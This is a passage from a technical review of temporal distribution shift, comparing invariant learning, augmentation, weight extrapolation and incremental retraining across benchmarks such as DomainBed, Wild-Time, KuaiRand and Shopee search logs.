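The convolutional network lost the most points but still had the highest accuracy on later years. The steadiest frozen encoder lost half of its advantage over guessing, so its decline in points was small mostly because it had little accuracy to lose. The averages also include models trained on the earliest photographs, which were close to guessing from the start. Among models trained up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points and ended up at 67.2%, while the convolutional networks lost 16.7 points and ended up at 80.3%.

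Predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews gave a similar result. Recurrent networks, which read a review word by word, had some of the lowest errors on reviews from their training period, but their errors grew fastest afterwards. One network's squared error rose from 0.68 to 0.80. The error of the steadiest frozen encoder, DeBERTa-v3, rose only from 0.81 to 0.85 but was still higher than the recurrent network's. Among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014, however, simpler networks overtook the recurrent ones on later reviews.

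On arXiv, where the task is to assign scientific papers to subjects, most models lost only about three points of AUC. DeBERTa-v3, the most stable model on reviews, lost 6.5 points and was one of the two least stable on arXiv. Robustness therefore seems to depend on the task as much as on the encoder.

Pretraining also helps in these tests because an encoder trained on modern images already contains information about the decades after 1944, even if the classifier on top doesn't, but a shop's pretrained encoder can't have seen next month's products. Holzinger and Colletti also didn't match the networks for size, and they present the study as describing the pattern, not proving its cause. For an operator who retrains often, the results favour the sharper model, since it starts well ahead and the next update can restore its period-specific features.

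Wang and colleagues tried to favour lasting relations directly by changing their encoder's training targets. The encoder predicts only later items that people often choose together with the current one, or that have similar descriptions, rather than whatever a shopper clicked next. This change raised click AUC by 0.0022 for the ranker with frozen embeddings and by 0.0019 for the version refreshed daily. If the filtered relations had helped mainly by lasting longer, the frozen version should have gained much more than the refreshed one, so cleaner training data seem a better explanation.

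### Drift in language data

Text from the web offers a longer record. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained separate language models of 411 million parameters on single years of web text and tested each on every other year. Some years are harder to predict than others, so they measured excess loss:

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t),$$

where $L(s,t)$ is the loss on text from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*. On all three collections they used, which start in 2013 and run to between 2022 and 2025, excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the years. It grew faster when the test year came after the training year. A likely reason is that later text still mentions earlier people and events, while earlier text can't mention later ones. A recommender has the same problem with products that don't exist yet.

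The text itself also moved away from its starting point, with its mix of topics and parts of speech differing more from 2013 almost every year. But part of the movement came from how the data were collected. The sharpest yearly change in topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, decided to cover many more websites. A shop that changes its display rules can create similar drift in its logs without any change in what people want.

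Thomas and colleagues then compared models trained on all earlier text with models trained on only the last five years. The shorter window usually gave better predictions for the next year on general web text and biomedical abstracts, but had no clear advantage on arXiv papers. This agrees with the small losses Holzinger and Colletti found on arXiv. The model with the better test results in the most recent year was the better of the two 97% of the time. On web text, the model with the better test results five years earlier was the better one only 51% of the time, which is about chance.

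Recent data also helped when labels were expensive. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on a fixed number of labelled examples to identify the causes of software vulnerabilities. Taking the examples from the latest year instead of from all earlier years raised accuracy on the next year's data by 2.63 percentage points on average.

### Forecasting the movement

Behaviour that keeps moving may still move predictably. Thomas and colleagues found some predictability in the scores of 19 open models on 12 dated benchmarks. When they predicted each year's score from the previous year's, the average error was about a third lower than when they used the mean of all past scores. With monthly scores the error was about a fifth lower, and all five forecasting methods they tried reduced it further. But they were predicting a single number per model, whereas an operator who wants a better recommender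 has to predict how thousands or millions of weights should change.

*Future Gradient Descent for Adapting the Temporal Shifting Data Distribution* (2022) proposes forecasting the gradient instead. If the operator had tomorrow's log, ordinary training could simply follow tomorrow's gradient. The method approximates that gradient by combining those of the last *b* periods:

$$\hat g_{T+1}(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{b}a_k\,\nabla\hat R_{T+1-k}(w).$$

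A small neural network chooses the coefficients $a_k$ from a summary of the features in each of those periods. When the data from period *T*+1 arrive, the method compares its forecast with the true gradient and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference. It makes this comparison only at weights the recommender passed through during training, because the forecast doesn't need to be accurate at weights that make the recommender useless.

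The supporting theory measures how much adjustment each deployed model would still need on its next period. Suppose the operator trains on the latest period alone until the gradient is no larger than $\delta$. Over *N* periods, with deployed weights $w_t$,

$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\|\nabla\hat R_t(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;2\delta^2+\frac2N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sup_w\|\nabla\hat R_t(w)-\nabla\hat R_{t-1}(w)\|^2 .$$

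Longer training reduces the first term but doesn't affect the second, which depends on how much consecutive periods differ. If the next period could be unrelated to earlier ones, no method could guarantee a result better by more than a constant factor. Forecasting can improve on this only when changes follow a pattern. A small gradient also shows only that the weights are near a local optimum, not that the predictions are good. *Future Gradient Descent* reports considerable improvements over several standard ways of updating a recommender.

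The method's recommended form uses non-negative coefficients that add up to one. A weighted sum of gradients is the gradient of a weighted sum of losses, so this amounts to weighted ERM with weights that adapt to the latest data. When the latest day resembles an earlier promotion, the forecast can give more weight to that promotion, but it can't go beyond what past periods contained.

Extrapolating a trend requires giving some past days negative coefficients. If a product's purchase rate was 1% yesterday and 2% today, a coefficient of 2 for today and −1 for yesterday predicts 3% tomorrow. This removes the lag behind a steady trend but multiplies the sampling variance by five. In the earlier window example, the best simple average had an error of 0.56 points, while extending a line through the last two days gives an error of 1.54 points. Fitting a line to the last ten days reduces the error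 to 0.47 points, but only if the trend stays straight through the eleventh day.

Extrapolation fails badly when a change reverses. The luxury item's rate was 1% the day before its one-day promotion and 5% during it, so a line through those two days predicts 9% for the next day. If the rate returns to 1%, the excess log loss is 0.061 nats, about two and a half times that of a model refitted to the promotion day, which predicts 5%.

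Some methods extrapolate a model's weights in the same way, treating the weights from successive periods as a time series. In the simplest version, the forecast adds the latest change once more:

$$\hat W_{T+1}=W_T+(W_T-W_{T-1}).$$

The weights must be comparable from one period to the next. Two separately trained networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which would make a line between their weights meaningless. Fine-tuning each model from the previous one makes such reordering less likely.

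Weight extrapolation works well when the best weights move regularly. If the best values of a pair of weights rotate by 15 degrees each period, the latest weights are off by 26% of their length and the extrapolated ones by only 7%. A common test of forecasting methods is regular by design in a similar way, using images of handwritten digits that turn by a fixed angle each period. On this test, the forecasting method LoTiC had about 53% lower error than its strongest competitor. On less regular public benchmarks, however, a 2025 comparison found that extrapolated weights did worse than the latest model.

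Some shopping behaviour changes on a regular schedule, such as around weekends, paydays and annual sales. An operator usually knows those dates in advance and can give them to the model as inputs, which is simpler than forecasting weights. Forecasting would add most where a trend is strong, smooth and not tied to known dates, and Shopee's measurements don't show that its drift has this form.

### Correcting drift without labels

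No method can, in general, correct for drift using only the new visits, before their purchase labels arrive. Suppose the same kinds of people view the luxury item as before, with the same recorded features, and either 1% or 5% of them will buy. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method has to make the same prediction. The best compromise is to predict about 2.8%, which has an excess log loss of about 0.008 nats in either case. More visits don't help, because they contain no information about which purchase rate is the true one.

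This limit applies when $P(y\mid x)$ can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. It doesn't rule out corrections that assume a particular kind of shift. Under pure covariate shift, the operator can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new visitors. Under label shift, the operator can estimate the new purchase rate from the inputs. If 80% of buyers and 30% of non-buyers read the reviews first, then 31% of visitors read them when the purchase rate is 2%, and 32% when it is 4%.

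The correction is reliable only if its assumption holds. Suppose a discount doubles the purchase rate from 2% to 4% but also makes buyers less careful, so that only 55% of them read the reviews. The share of all visitors who read reviews would stay at 31%, and the method would detect no change.

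## Does invariant learning beat ordinary training on public benchmarks?

On public benchmarks, invariant learning has rarely beaten ERM by a clear margin. These benchmarks use photographs, satellite images, text and hospital records instead of clicks, but researchers can use them to compare many methods on the same data.

### DomainBed and equal tuning

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for making predictions in an unfamiliar domain. They had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning rules, so a new method's lead over ERM could have come from any of these differences. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also worked on the original IRM paper, compared ERM with eight alternatives under identical conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

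Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image collections, each with several domains. One collection, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random settings per method. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They used three rules for choosing the best of the 20 settings. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out domains, in per cent.

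| Data for choosing the settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.1 |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published averages on four of the collections. On the collection with photographs and sketches, it reached 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's results mainly to a larger network, image augmentation and careful tuning. They accept that older methods might have improved with the same changes, but the eight they tested had those changes and gained no real lead over ERM.

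IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST, the digit task with a misleading colour. On that task, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% when the researchers chose settings on the test domain. When they used held-out training examples instead, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. On the other six collections, IRM averaged 1.8 points less than ERM even with settings chosen on the test domain.

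In those six collections, changing the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct. That is close to pure covariate shift, where even the researchers who proposed V-REx don't expect IRM to help. DomainBed is therefore good evidence against using IRM as a general upgrade, but only one of its tasks has the kind of misleading feature IRM was designed for. *DISCERN* (2026), a paper on medical prediction, still cites DomainBed as evidence that ERM is strong.

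### Choosing settings without future data

An operator can't use the rule in the table's last row, because examples from the next period don't exist yet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that every such rule depends on an assumption about how future data will relate to past data. Choosing settings on held-out examples from past periods works well only if the next period resembles those periods. Holding out whole periods depends on the assumption that the next period will differ from past ones about as much as they differ from each other.

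In the promotion-badge example, suppose the operator trains on the first period, when the badge's correlation with purchase is 0.8, and validates on the second, when it is 0.6. The badge predictor has a loss of 0.68 and the preference predictor 0.75, so the operator keeps the badge predictor. If the correlation then reverses to −0.8 in the third period, the badge predictor's loss is 2.61. Its average loss over the two validation steps is then about 1.6, so by the same rule the operator would choose the preference predictor.

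Validating on each next period can therefore show the value of invariance, but only after at least one reversal has already caused harm. With a badge coefficient of 0.7, this rule selects the preference for invariance if more than about one in nine past periods were reversals.

Leaving out whole domains also gives each trial model less varied training data. In DomainBed, this method gave worse results than using held-out examples from the training domains, although most of the difference came from Colored MNIST. On the other six collections, ERM's average accuracy differed by less than a percentage point between the two methods.

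### Wild-Time: training on the past, testing on later years

DomainBed's domains have no order in time. Yao and colleagues designed Wild-Time to test prediction across years, and compared 13 methods on six tasks from five datasets. Two tasks use the yearbook photographs and satellite images described earlier. Two use records from one hospital, one to predict whether a patient will die there and the other to predict readmission within 15 days. The last two are classifying HuffPost headlines into 11 topics and arXiv paper titles into 172 subject categories.

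In the main test, the models train on earlier years and stay fixed for all later years. IRM uses sliding time windows as its environments. LISA blends examples with the same label and ignores their dates, so here it is closer to augmentation. The table gives percentage accuracy on later years, except for mortality, where it gives AUC × 100. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Task | ERM | Fine-tuning | IRM with time windows | LISA |
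|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbooks | 79.5 ± 6.2 | 82.0 ± 1.5 | 80.5 ± 3.5 | 83.7 ± 4.6 |
| Satellite images | 54.1 ± 0.3 | 44.2 ± 0.6 | 45.0 ± 1.2 | 52.3 ± 0.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 61.3 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 3.7 | 56.5 ± 3.4 | 56.9 ± 1.0 |
| Hospital mortality | 72.9 ± 9.0 | 63.4 ± 1.9 | 76.2 ± 6.3 | 76.3 ± 8.9 |
| HuffPost headlines | 70.4 ± 1.2 | 69.6 ± 0.1 | 70.2 ± 1.1 | 70.0 ± 0.6 |
| arXiv titles | 45.9 ± 1.0 | 50.3 ± 0.4 | 35.8 ± 0.9 | 47.8 ± 0.5 |

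IRM beat ERM on yearbooks and mortality and lost on the other four tasks. Neither win is distinguishable from chance. IRM led by 1.0 point on yearbooks, where the standard error of the difference is about 4.1, and by 3.3 points on mortality, where it is 6.3. A lead the size of the one on mortality would need about 45 runs of each method to reach twice its standard error. By contrast, IRM's losses on satellite images and arXiv are about 13 times their standard errors.

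The yearbook lead also disappeared when Jeong and colleagues scored the trained models that Wild-Time's developers had released. ERM reached 80.9% and IRM 78.0%. Refitting the final stage with time-based weights raised IRM to 80.2%, which was still below ERM's score without refitting.

Invariant learning looks more promising on mortality prediction, where CORAL (78.0) and group DRO (76.9) also had higher averages than ERM. But Yao and colleagues cite earlier work on the same hospital database in which such methods produced less robust models than ERM on several tasks, including mortality.

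IRM is supposed to give up some accuracy in the training period to gain accuracy later. On arXiv, it scored 46.3% on held-out titles from the training years, compared with ERM's 53.8%, and then fell by more than 10 points on later years, while ERM fell by about 8. On satellite images, IRM fell by 1.6 points and ERM by 4.0, but IRM started 11.5 points behind. Methods as different as fine-tuning, group DRO and SimCLR all scored about 44% or 45% on later satellite images, so part of IRM's deficit may come from the training procedure rather than the penalty.

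LISA clearly beat ERM only on arXiv, by 1.9 points, and clearly lost to it on satellite images, so its results are not strong evidence for blending either.

Yao and colleagues' results contradict their claim that incremental methods do worse than invariant ones on every task except yearbooks. On arXiv, plain fine-tuning beat every invariant method. On readmission, the four incremental methods scored between 62.2% and 66.4%, while no invariant method exceeded 58.8%. The invariant methods scored much higher on mortality, and on headlines the two groups' scores overlapped.

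### How much accuracy there was to recover

For each dataset, Yao and colleagues tried a range of cutoff dates and kept the one where ERM's accuracy fell most. This made the test hard for ERM in particular and should have favored the alternatives, so their failure to outperform ERM is more convincing.

The researchers also trained ERM on examples from every year, including the test years, to check whether the later examples were simply harder. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 57.8% on satellite images, from 45.9% to 52.1% on arXiv and from 70.4% to 78.1% on headlines. AUC on mortality rose from 72.9 to 91.0. These gains may be inflated because, from the description, the training and test data seem to overlap.

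Even so, the temporal gaps roughly indicate how much a method could gain by coping better with change. On satellite images, the gap is less than four points. Replacing a small network with the one used in the main test raised ERM's accuracy on those images by about six points, from 48.0% to 54.1%, so the choice of network mattered more than the temporal gap. The potential gain on mortality is much larger, which is another reason to repeat that test with many more runs.

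Adding the later years to the training data unexpectedly lowered accuracy on the readmission task from 61.3% to 57.2%. A lack of recent examples therefore doesn't seem to explain that task's drop in accuracy over time, and its results are weak evidence about which method handles temporal shift best.

### A stricter streaming test in 2025

A model that stays fixed for decades is a poor stand-in for one that is updated regularly. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) therefore updated their models at each date, using only past data, and tested them on several later periods. They used four Wild-Time datasets and a collection of news articles. The Wild-Time tests covered the next three years for headlines, six years for satellite images and arXiv titles, and ten years for yearbooks.

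The ERM model was trained on all data up to the current date. The latest checkpoint was fine-tuned from the previous model on only the newest data. Another method extrapolated the weights along their most recent change. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | IRM | Latest checkpoint | Extrapolated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbooks | 92.1 ± 0.9 | 90.2 ± 1.2 | 92.6 ± 0.5 | 81.8 ± 0.7 |
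| HuffPost headlines | 69.4 ± 0.8 | 68.3 ± 0.6 | 70.6 ± 0.8 | 66.3 ± 1.8 |
| arXiv titles | 42.8 ± 0.3 | 39.4 ± 0.4 | 47.3 ± 0.3 | 40.7 ± 0.9 |
| Satellite images | 32.8 ± 0.4 | 30.5 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 0.5 | 12.5 ± 3.8 |

IRM trailed ERM on all four datasets, by 1.1 to 3.4 points, and each gap is larger than the standard deviation of either method's runs. IRM also trailed the latest checkpoint on all four, by 1.8 to 8.0 points. This second comparison matters most to an operator who already fine-tunes a model, since using the latest checkpoint requires no extra work.

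The IRM figures for yearbooks and arXiv may be wrong, because they match those for the replay method A-GEM to the last digit, including the variation between runs. Someone probably copied one method's results into the other's row, and it is unclear which are correct. The two methods' figures differ on headlines and satellite images, where IRM still lost to ERM.

No method was best on every dataset. EWC, the weight-penalty method, had the highest accuracy on yearbook (92.8%) but only 18.0% on satellite images. The latest checkpoint beat ERM by 4.5 points on arXiv and 1.2 on headlines, and the two were close on the other datasets. Group DRO and CORAL did worse than ERM on all four datasets.

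### Why extrapolating the weights failed

Extrapolation was the most ambitious method in the study. Madaan and colleagues used the weight forecast described earlier, but multiplied the latest change by a factor $\alpha$. For periods of equal length, this gives

$$\hat W=W_t+\alpha\,(W_t-W_{t-1}).$$

A negative $\alpha$ moves the weights back towards the previous model.

The chosen $\alpha$ was the value that, applied one period earlier, would have given the best predictions for the current period. This rule is fair because it uses no future data. Extrapolation still did worse than the latest checkpoint on every dataset, although the satellite figure is unreliable because its reported average of 12.5% is lower than its reported worst-period result of 14.7%, which is impossible. On news summaries one and two years ahead, extrapolation had a perplexity of 9.27, compared with 7.58 for the latest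 checkpoint. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per word or word fragment, so lower is better.

The researchers then tuned $\alpha$ on future summaries, which a real operator couldn't do, to test whether a bad choice of $\alpha$ was to blame. The best value varied a lot from month to month and was often below 1. It was sometimes negative, meaning that the latest change in the weights was in the wrong direction.

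A small simulation by Madaan and colleagues suggests why extrapolating a neural network's weights can fail. They generated data from a linear rule whose coefficients changed smoothly over time. Linear regression recovered the coefficients, and extrapolating them worked well. A small neural network could learn the same rule, but different sets of weights can compute the same function, so its weights changed irregularly and extrapolating them failed.

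Starting each model from the previous one made the path of the weights smoother and improved all the methods that combine checkpoints, but not enough to make extrapolation useful. Averaging old checkpoints also did worse than using the latest one. The safest adjustment on the news data was to multiply all the latest weights by a number slightly below 1, which makes the model less confident. In the yearly summary test, this lowered perplexity only from 7.58 to 7.56.

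### Comparisons from 2026

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, reran several Wild-Time methods from scratch on yearbooks and satellite images. They included CORAL but not IRM, and their version of ERM trained on each year separately. On future satellite images, CORAL reached 24.8%, ERM 25.7% and fine-tuning 27.1%. On future yearbooks, CORAL reached 87.5%, ERM 91.8% and fine-tuning 92.4%. The researchers don't report variation between runs, so the small satellite gaps may be noise, but CORAL again failed to beat ERM or fine-tuning.

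They also argue that researchers blame too much of the decline over time on models failing to adapt. A later year may simply be harder, even for a model trained on it. Their adaptation score divides a model's accuracy on the next *n* periods by the accuracy of models trained on those periods:

$$\text{score}_t=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}A(t,t+k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}A(t+k,t+k)},$$

where $A(t,\tau)$ is the accuracy on period $\tau$ of a model trained at *t*. In one yearbook model from around 1970, accuracy fell from about 99% on its own period to 77% on later ones, but the score was about 90%. That implies that up-to-date models would have averaged only about 86%. Roughly nine of the 22 lost points came from the model being out of date, and the rest came from harder photographs.

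This score helps correct estimates of the problem's size, but it can make a weak method look good because it compares each method with itself. CORAL's lowest score on yearbooks was 82.5% and ERM's was 73.1%, although CORAL's lowest accuracy was nine points lower than ERM's. Accuracy on the next period is the better measure for choosing between methods.

The house-price test by Wang and colleagues gave results more favorable to invariant learning. Basic IRM did slightly worse than ERM, which had a mean squared error of 0.466. Of two newer variants, IRM-TV had almost the same error as ERM (0.462), and OOD-TV-IRM had an error about 6% lower than ERM's (0.440).

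These results and the larger gains from inferred environments are the best so far for invariant learning on dated data, and they suggest that the basic IRM penalty is a poor guide to how well the whole approach can work. But the dates are when the houses were built, not when they were sold, so the test measures transfer between older and newer buildings rather than the ability to forecast next year's prices.

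### Whether the tests were fair to IRM

These benchmarks may understate how well IRM can do, because Wild-Time and the 2025 study both used a penalty weight of 1.0 on every dataset. In the badge example, IRM needed a weight of about 12 to reject the badge, or 44 when it could combine both features. Weights aren't directly comparable between tasks, but 1.0 could easily be too low.

IRM scored ten points below ERM on arXiv, whereas a penalty too weak to matter should have left the two close. A smaller weight would probably recover some of that loss, but only by making IRM more like ERM. A larger weight might still help on some datasets. DomainBed tried a range of settings and found no advantage on ordinary images, but that doesn't rule out an advantage on data that change over time. The missing experiment is to tune IRM's penalty the way Madaan and colleagues tuned $\alpha$, by predicting each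 past period from earlier ones.

Time windows may also be poor environments. Yao and colleagues tried three versions of IRM on arXiv data, and accuracy was 35.1% without time windows, 35.8% with overlapping windows and 38.9% with separate ones. The choice of windows clearly matters, but the best version was still seven points behind ERM. Poor windows also can't explain the DomainBed results, since its domains have natural boundaries. The gains on house prices leave this objection partly open, because neither Wild-Time nor the 2025 study tested inferred environments.

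Changing label frequencies could be a bigger problem than the choice of windows. Yao and colleagues found that label frequencies changed over time in all their tasks, and as the payday example showed, a change in base rates alone can make IRM's constraint impossible to meet. The 172 arXiv categories grow and shrink at different speeds, so IRM may be discarding useful words because the popularity of a subject changed. If so, allowing each window its own base rates should help more than moving the boundaries, though the benchmark didn't test this.

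The objection that past data can't be used to select for future robustness is correct for Colored MNIST, where IRM gained 18 points when its settings were chosen on the test domain. It doesn't explain IRM's results on DomainBed's other datasets, where IRM trailed ERM even with this advantage. It is also an odd defence of a method meant for deployment, because a good setting might exist but the operator has no future data with which to find it.

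The most serious objection is that these datasets may not contain the misleading features that IRM targets. Yao and colleagues themselves note that invariant methods do well on artificial tasks such as Colored MNIST but not on natural shifts. Tan and colleagues report that IRM's advantage depends on sample size and on how common and strong the misleading correlation is. They also cite a 2021 case study of language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), in which IRM improved little on ERM under realistic conditions.

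Medical studies offer some support for the objection. Studies summarised in *DISCERN* found that models predicting intensive-care deaths used site-specific features as shortcuts, and that a related method, anchor regression, helped models transfer across nine intensive-care databases. Wild-Time's medical data all come from one hospital, so models trained on them could not learn which features vary between hospitals.

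Wild-Time also deliberately excludes sudden shifts. It omits a dataset on drug-protein binding strength because performance dropped abruptly in 2017. The correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.72 when training included all years, but 0.36 when the training data ended before the test years. Frequent retraining handles gradual change well, so the benchmark mostly covers conditions where invariance is least needed.

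That leaves open whether invariant learning would help after an abrupt reversal. Yao and colleagues warn that an invariant relation may hold only for a limited time. A better test would use dated data with several known reversals, tune IRM's penalty on the earlier reversals, and compare IRM with the latest checkpoint on the later ones.

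## What invariant learning and augmentation add to a working recommender

Zhu and colleagues compared invariant learning and augmentation on logs from Shopee's product search, a setting where an operator might use these methods. None of the benchmarks in the previous section uses clicks or purchases. The baseline was incremental ERM, which updates the model each day on new data alone. They compared this baseline with three invariant learning methods, augmentation alone, contrastive learning, and ELBO_TDS, which adds a self-supervised objective to augmentation.

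### Thirteen days of shop searches

The smaller Shopee dataset covers 13 days, with the last day held out for testing. It has about 650 million rows, according to the documentation for its public release, Hugging Face's *Large-Scale Search Recommendation Dataset for Temporal Distribution Shift*. Each row pairs a search request with one product. Shoppers clicked on the product in about 14.4% of rows and bought it in about 0.4%.

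| Method | Click AUC | Click GAUC | Purchase AUC | Purchase GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental ERM | 0.7977 | 0.7910 | 0.8920 | 0.8228 |
| Augmentation alone | 0.7982 | 0.7905 | 0.8917 | 0.8249 |
| IRM | 0.7775 | 0.7715 | 0.8421 | 0.7831 |
| V-REx | 0.7827 | 0.7764 | 0.8446 | 0.7898 |
| Risk variance penalisation | 0.7821 | 0.7756 | 0.8419 | 0.7838 |
| Contrastive learning, same alterations | 0.8012 | 0.7941 | 0.8894 | 0.8228 |
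| ELBO_TDS | 0.8042 | 0.7976 | 0.8934 | 0.8297 |

Training on altered copies without the new objective made almost no difference. ELBO_TDS did slightly better than ERM on every measure. It cut the share of wrongly ordered click pairs from 20.2% to 19.6%, and of purchase pairs from 10.8% to 10.7%. Its gain in purchase GAUC was larger, at 0.0069, which is encouraging because a search page ranks products for one shopper at a time.

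The test day has about 200,000 purchases, so the sampling error of a single purchase AUC is roughly 0.0005. The choice of test examples therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gain of 0.0014. Variation between training runs might explain it, but Zhu and colleagues don't report that variation for this dataset. Replacing the plain network with MMoE, which shares several subnetworks between prediction tasks, changed ERM's purchase AUC by 0.0025. ELBO_TDS still beat ERM with MMoE, by 0.0035 on clicks and 0.0030 on purchases, so its advantage doesn't depend on one architecture.

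ELBO_TDS also has a linear encoding layer that the ERM model lacks, so the two models differ in architecture as well as objective. The contrastive baseline is a better control because it has the same layer and uses the same alterations as ELBO_TDS. ELBO_TDS beat it by 0.0030 on clicks and 0.0040 on purchases, which suggests that its objective suits this data better than the baseline's InfoNCE objective.

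Zhu and colleagues attribute the contrastive model's weak purchase results to representation collapse, arguing that predicting rare purchases depends on individual details. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but a model can rank purchases badly for other reasons. A direct test would measure how well each model's representations predict a detail such as price sensitivity.

### What the alterations contribute

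To see which alterations mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained ELBO_TDS with one kind at a time.

| Features altered | Click AUC | Purchase AUC | Purchase GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (incremental ERM) | 0.7977 | 0.8920 | 0.8228 |
| Statistics, such as click rates | 0.8040 | 0.8935 | 0.8294 |
| Action histories | 0.8036 | 0.8930 | 0.8295 |
| Categories | 0.8020 | 0.8935 | 0.8285 |
| All three | 0.8042 | 0.8934 | 0.8297 |

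Altering only the statistics produced 97% of the full gain in click AUC, compared with 91% for only the histories and 66% for only the categories. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that statistics fluctuate most and need the most regularisation. But the lead over histories is small, and on purchases, altering any one kind did about as well as altering all three.

If each alteration protected the model against a different kind of change, using all three should help more than using one. The overlap suggests that much of the benefit comes from something the three versions share, such as the reconstruction loss or the noise the encoder adds. The ERM row can't isolate this, because it lacks both the new objective and the alterations. Training ELBO_TDS on unaltered records would provide the missing control.

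The strength of the alterations also needs tuning, because alterations that are too weak don't imitate real fluctuations and ones that are too strong add noise. Zhu and colleagues found that purchase predictions were more sensitive to this strength than click predictions, probably because purchases are rarer and each one has more influence on the model.

The number of altered copies per record matters less, since accuracy was roughly the same with one as with four. Training on a batch took 995 milliseconds with ERM, 999 with one copy and 1,611 with four, so an operator could start with one copy and avoid a 62% increase over ERM. Serving time hardly changed in either case.

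### Why the invariant methods did so badly

IRM put about 15.8% of purchase pairs in the wrong order, compared with 10.8% for ERM, a very large increase in error for a production ranker. When Zhu and colleagues tested each day's checkpoint on the following day, ERM improved as training went on, while the invariant methods got worse.

They suggest two causes. The methods may have failed to find relations that really were stable. They may also have overfitted because they trained on past periods several times, whereas ERM and ELBO_TDS used each day's data once.

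Two details suggest that repeated training hurt the invariant methods. The three methods have different penalties, yet their purchase AUCs were all between 0.047 and 0.050 below ERM's. Zhu and colleagues also say they tuned every method by grid search, and with a penalty close to zero, IRM is just ERM trained repeatedly on old data. Either the search didn't include small enough penalties, or repeated training alone caused much of the drop. Training ERM on the same old data the same number of times would distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

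Overfitting may not fully explain IRM's drop in AUC here. In the later Shopee stream, replay lowered purchase AUC by 0.013, about a quarter of that drop. The streams and models differ, so the comparison is only rough.

Zhu and colleagues also describe the environments as "past time spans" without giving their length or number. Even if each training day was a separate environment, there were only 11 environments for about 200 features, which is probably too few under the linear theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues.

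The result is therefore good evidence that operators shouldn't expect a standard invariance penalty to help an incremental recommender. It is weaker evidence about invariant learning that uses well-chosen environments, such as past promotions, and trains in a single pass over the data.

The tuning may have favoured ELBO_TDS too. Zhu and colleagues list ranges for it that allow 1,620 combinations, not counting the learning rate, whereas IRM adds little more than a penalty weight and a choice of periods. More settings give a method more chances to fit the validation day. Using a separate test day limits this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the validation and test days are consecutive and may be unusually similar.

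### The public video data

The public dataset KuaiRand-1K allows a similar comparison. Zhu and colleagues divided it into ten equal time spans, trained on the first eight, chose settings on the ninth and tested on the tenth. In the table, the figures for likes come from a model trained only on likes, and those for follows come from a model trained on both. The ± figures show variation between runs.

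| Method | Likes, AUC | Likes, GAUC | Follows, AUC | Follows, GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9053 ± 0.0029 | 0.5086 | 0.7816 ± 0.0134 | 0.5016 |
| Augmentation alone | 0.9032 ± 0.0035 | 0.5013 | 0.7952 ± 0.0045 | 0.4997 |
| IRM | 0.9043 ± 0.0019 | 0.5079 | 0.7816 ± 0.0161 | 0.5016 |
| Contrastive learning, same alterations | 0.9072 ± 0.0006 | 0.5020 | 0.8101 ± 0.0050 | 0.4998 |
| ELBO_TDS | 0.9112 ± 0.0008 | 0.5191 | 0.8260 ± 0.0030 | 0.5024 |

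IRM tied with ERM on this dataset. Zhu and colleagues explain that the dataset is small and heavily sampled, so the models underfit it and repeated training does less harm. This agrees with the overfitting explanation for Shopee, but also means that reducing the harm from repeated training was not enough to make IRM useful.

ELBO_TDS had the highest AUC on both tasks, by more than the variation between runs. Its gains were much smaller in GAUC, which compares videos only within each user. On follows, AUC rose by 0.044 but GAUC rose by only 0.0008, so nearly all the improvement came from telling users apart rather than from ranking each user's videos better.

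GAUC was close to 0.5 for every method, and the best result was 0.519, on likes. The table doesn't support Zhu and colleagues' description of ELBO_TDS as keeping strong GAUC on this data. The KuaiRand-1K results show that the objective can help on a second platform, but they provide very little evidence about personal ranking.

### Forty days and 28 billion training examples

On the 13-day data, accuracy was still rising when the log ended, so a method that only learned faster than ERM could look more robust. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained ERM, ELBO_TDS and two self-supervised baselines to convergence on a 40-day Shopee dataset. The table gives each method's average next-day improvement over ERM.

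| Method | Click AUC | Click GAUC | Purchase AUC | Purchase GAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO4Rec | +0.05% | +0.01% | −0.02% | +0.05% |
| Contrastive learning, same alterations | +0.51% | +0.34% | +0.34% | +0.28% |
| ELBO_TDS | +0.93% | +1.02% | +0.69% | +0.73% |

DINO4Rec, which adapts an image method to train one encoder to match the output of another, added almost nothing. ELBO_TDS still beat ERM, and its improvement in purchase AUC was more than four times as large as on the 13-day data. This is the best offline evidence for ELBO_TDS, because the result averages over many test days and is hard to explain by faster early learning.

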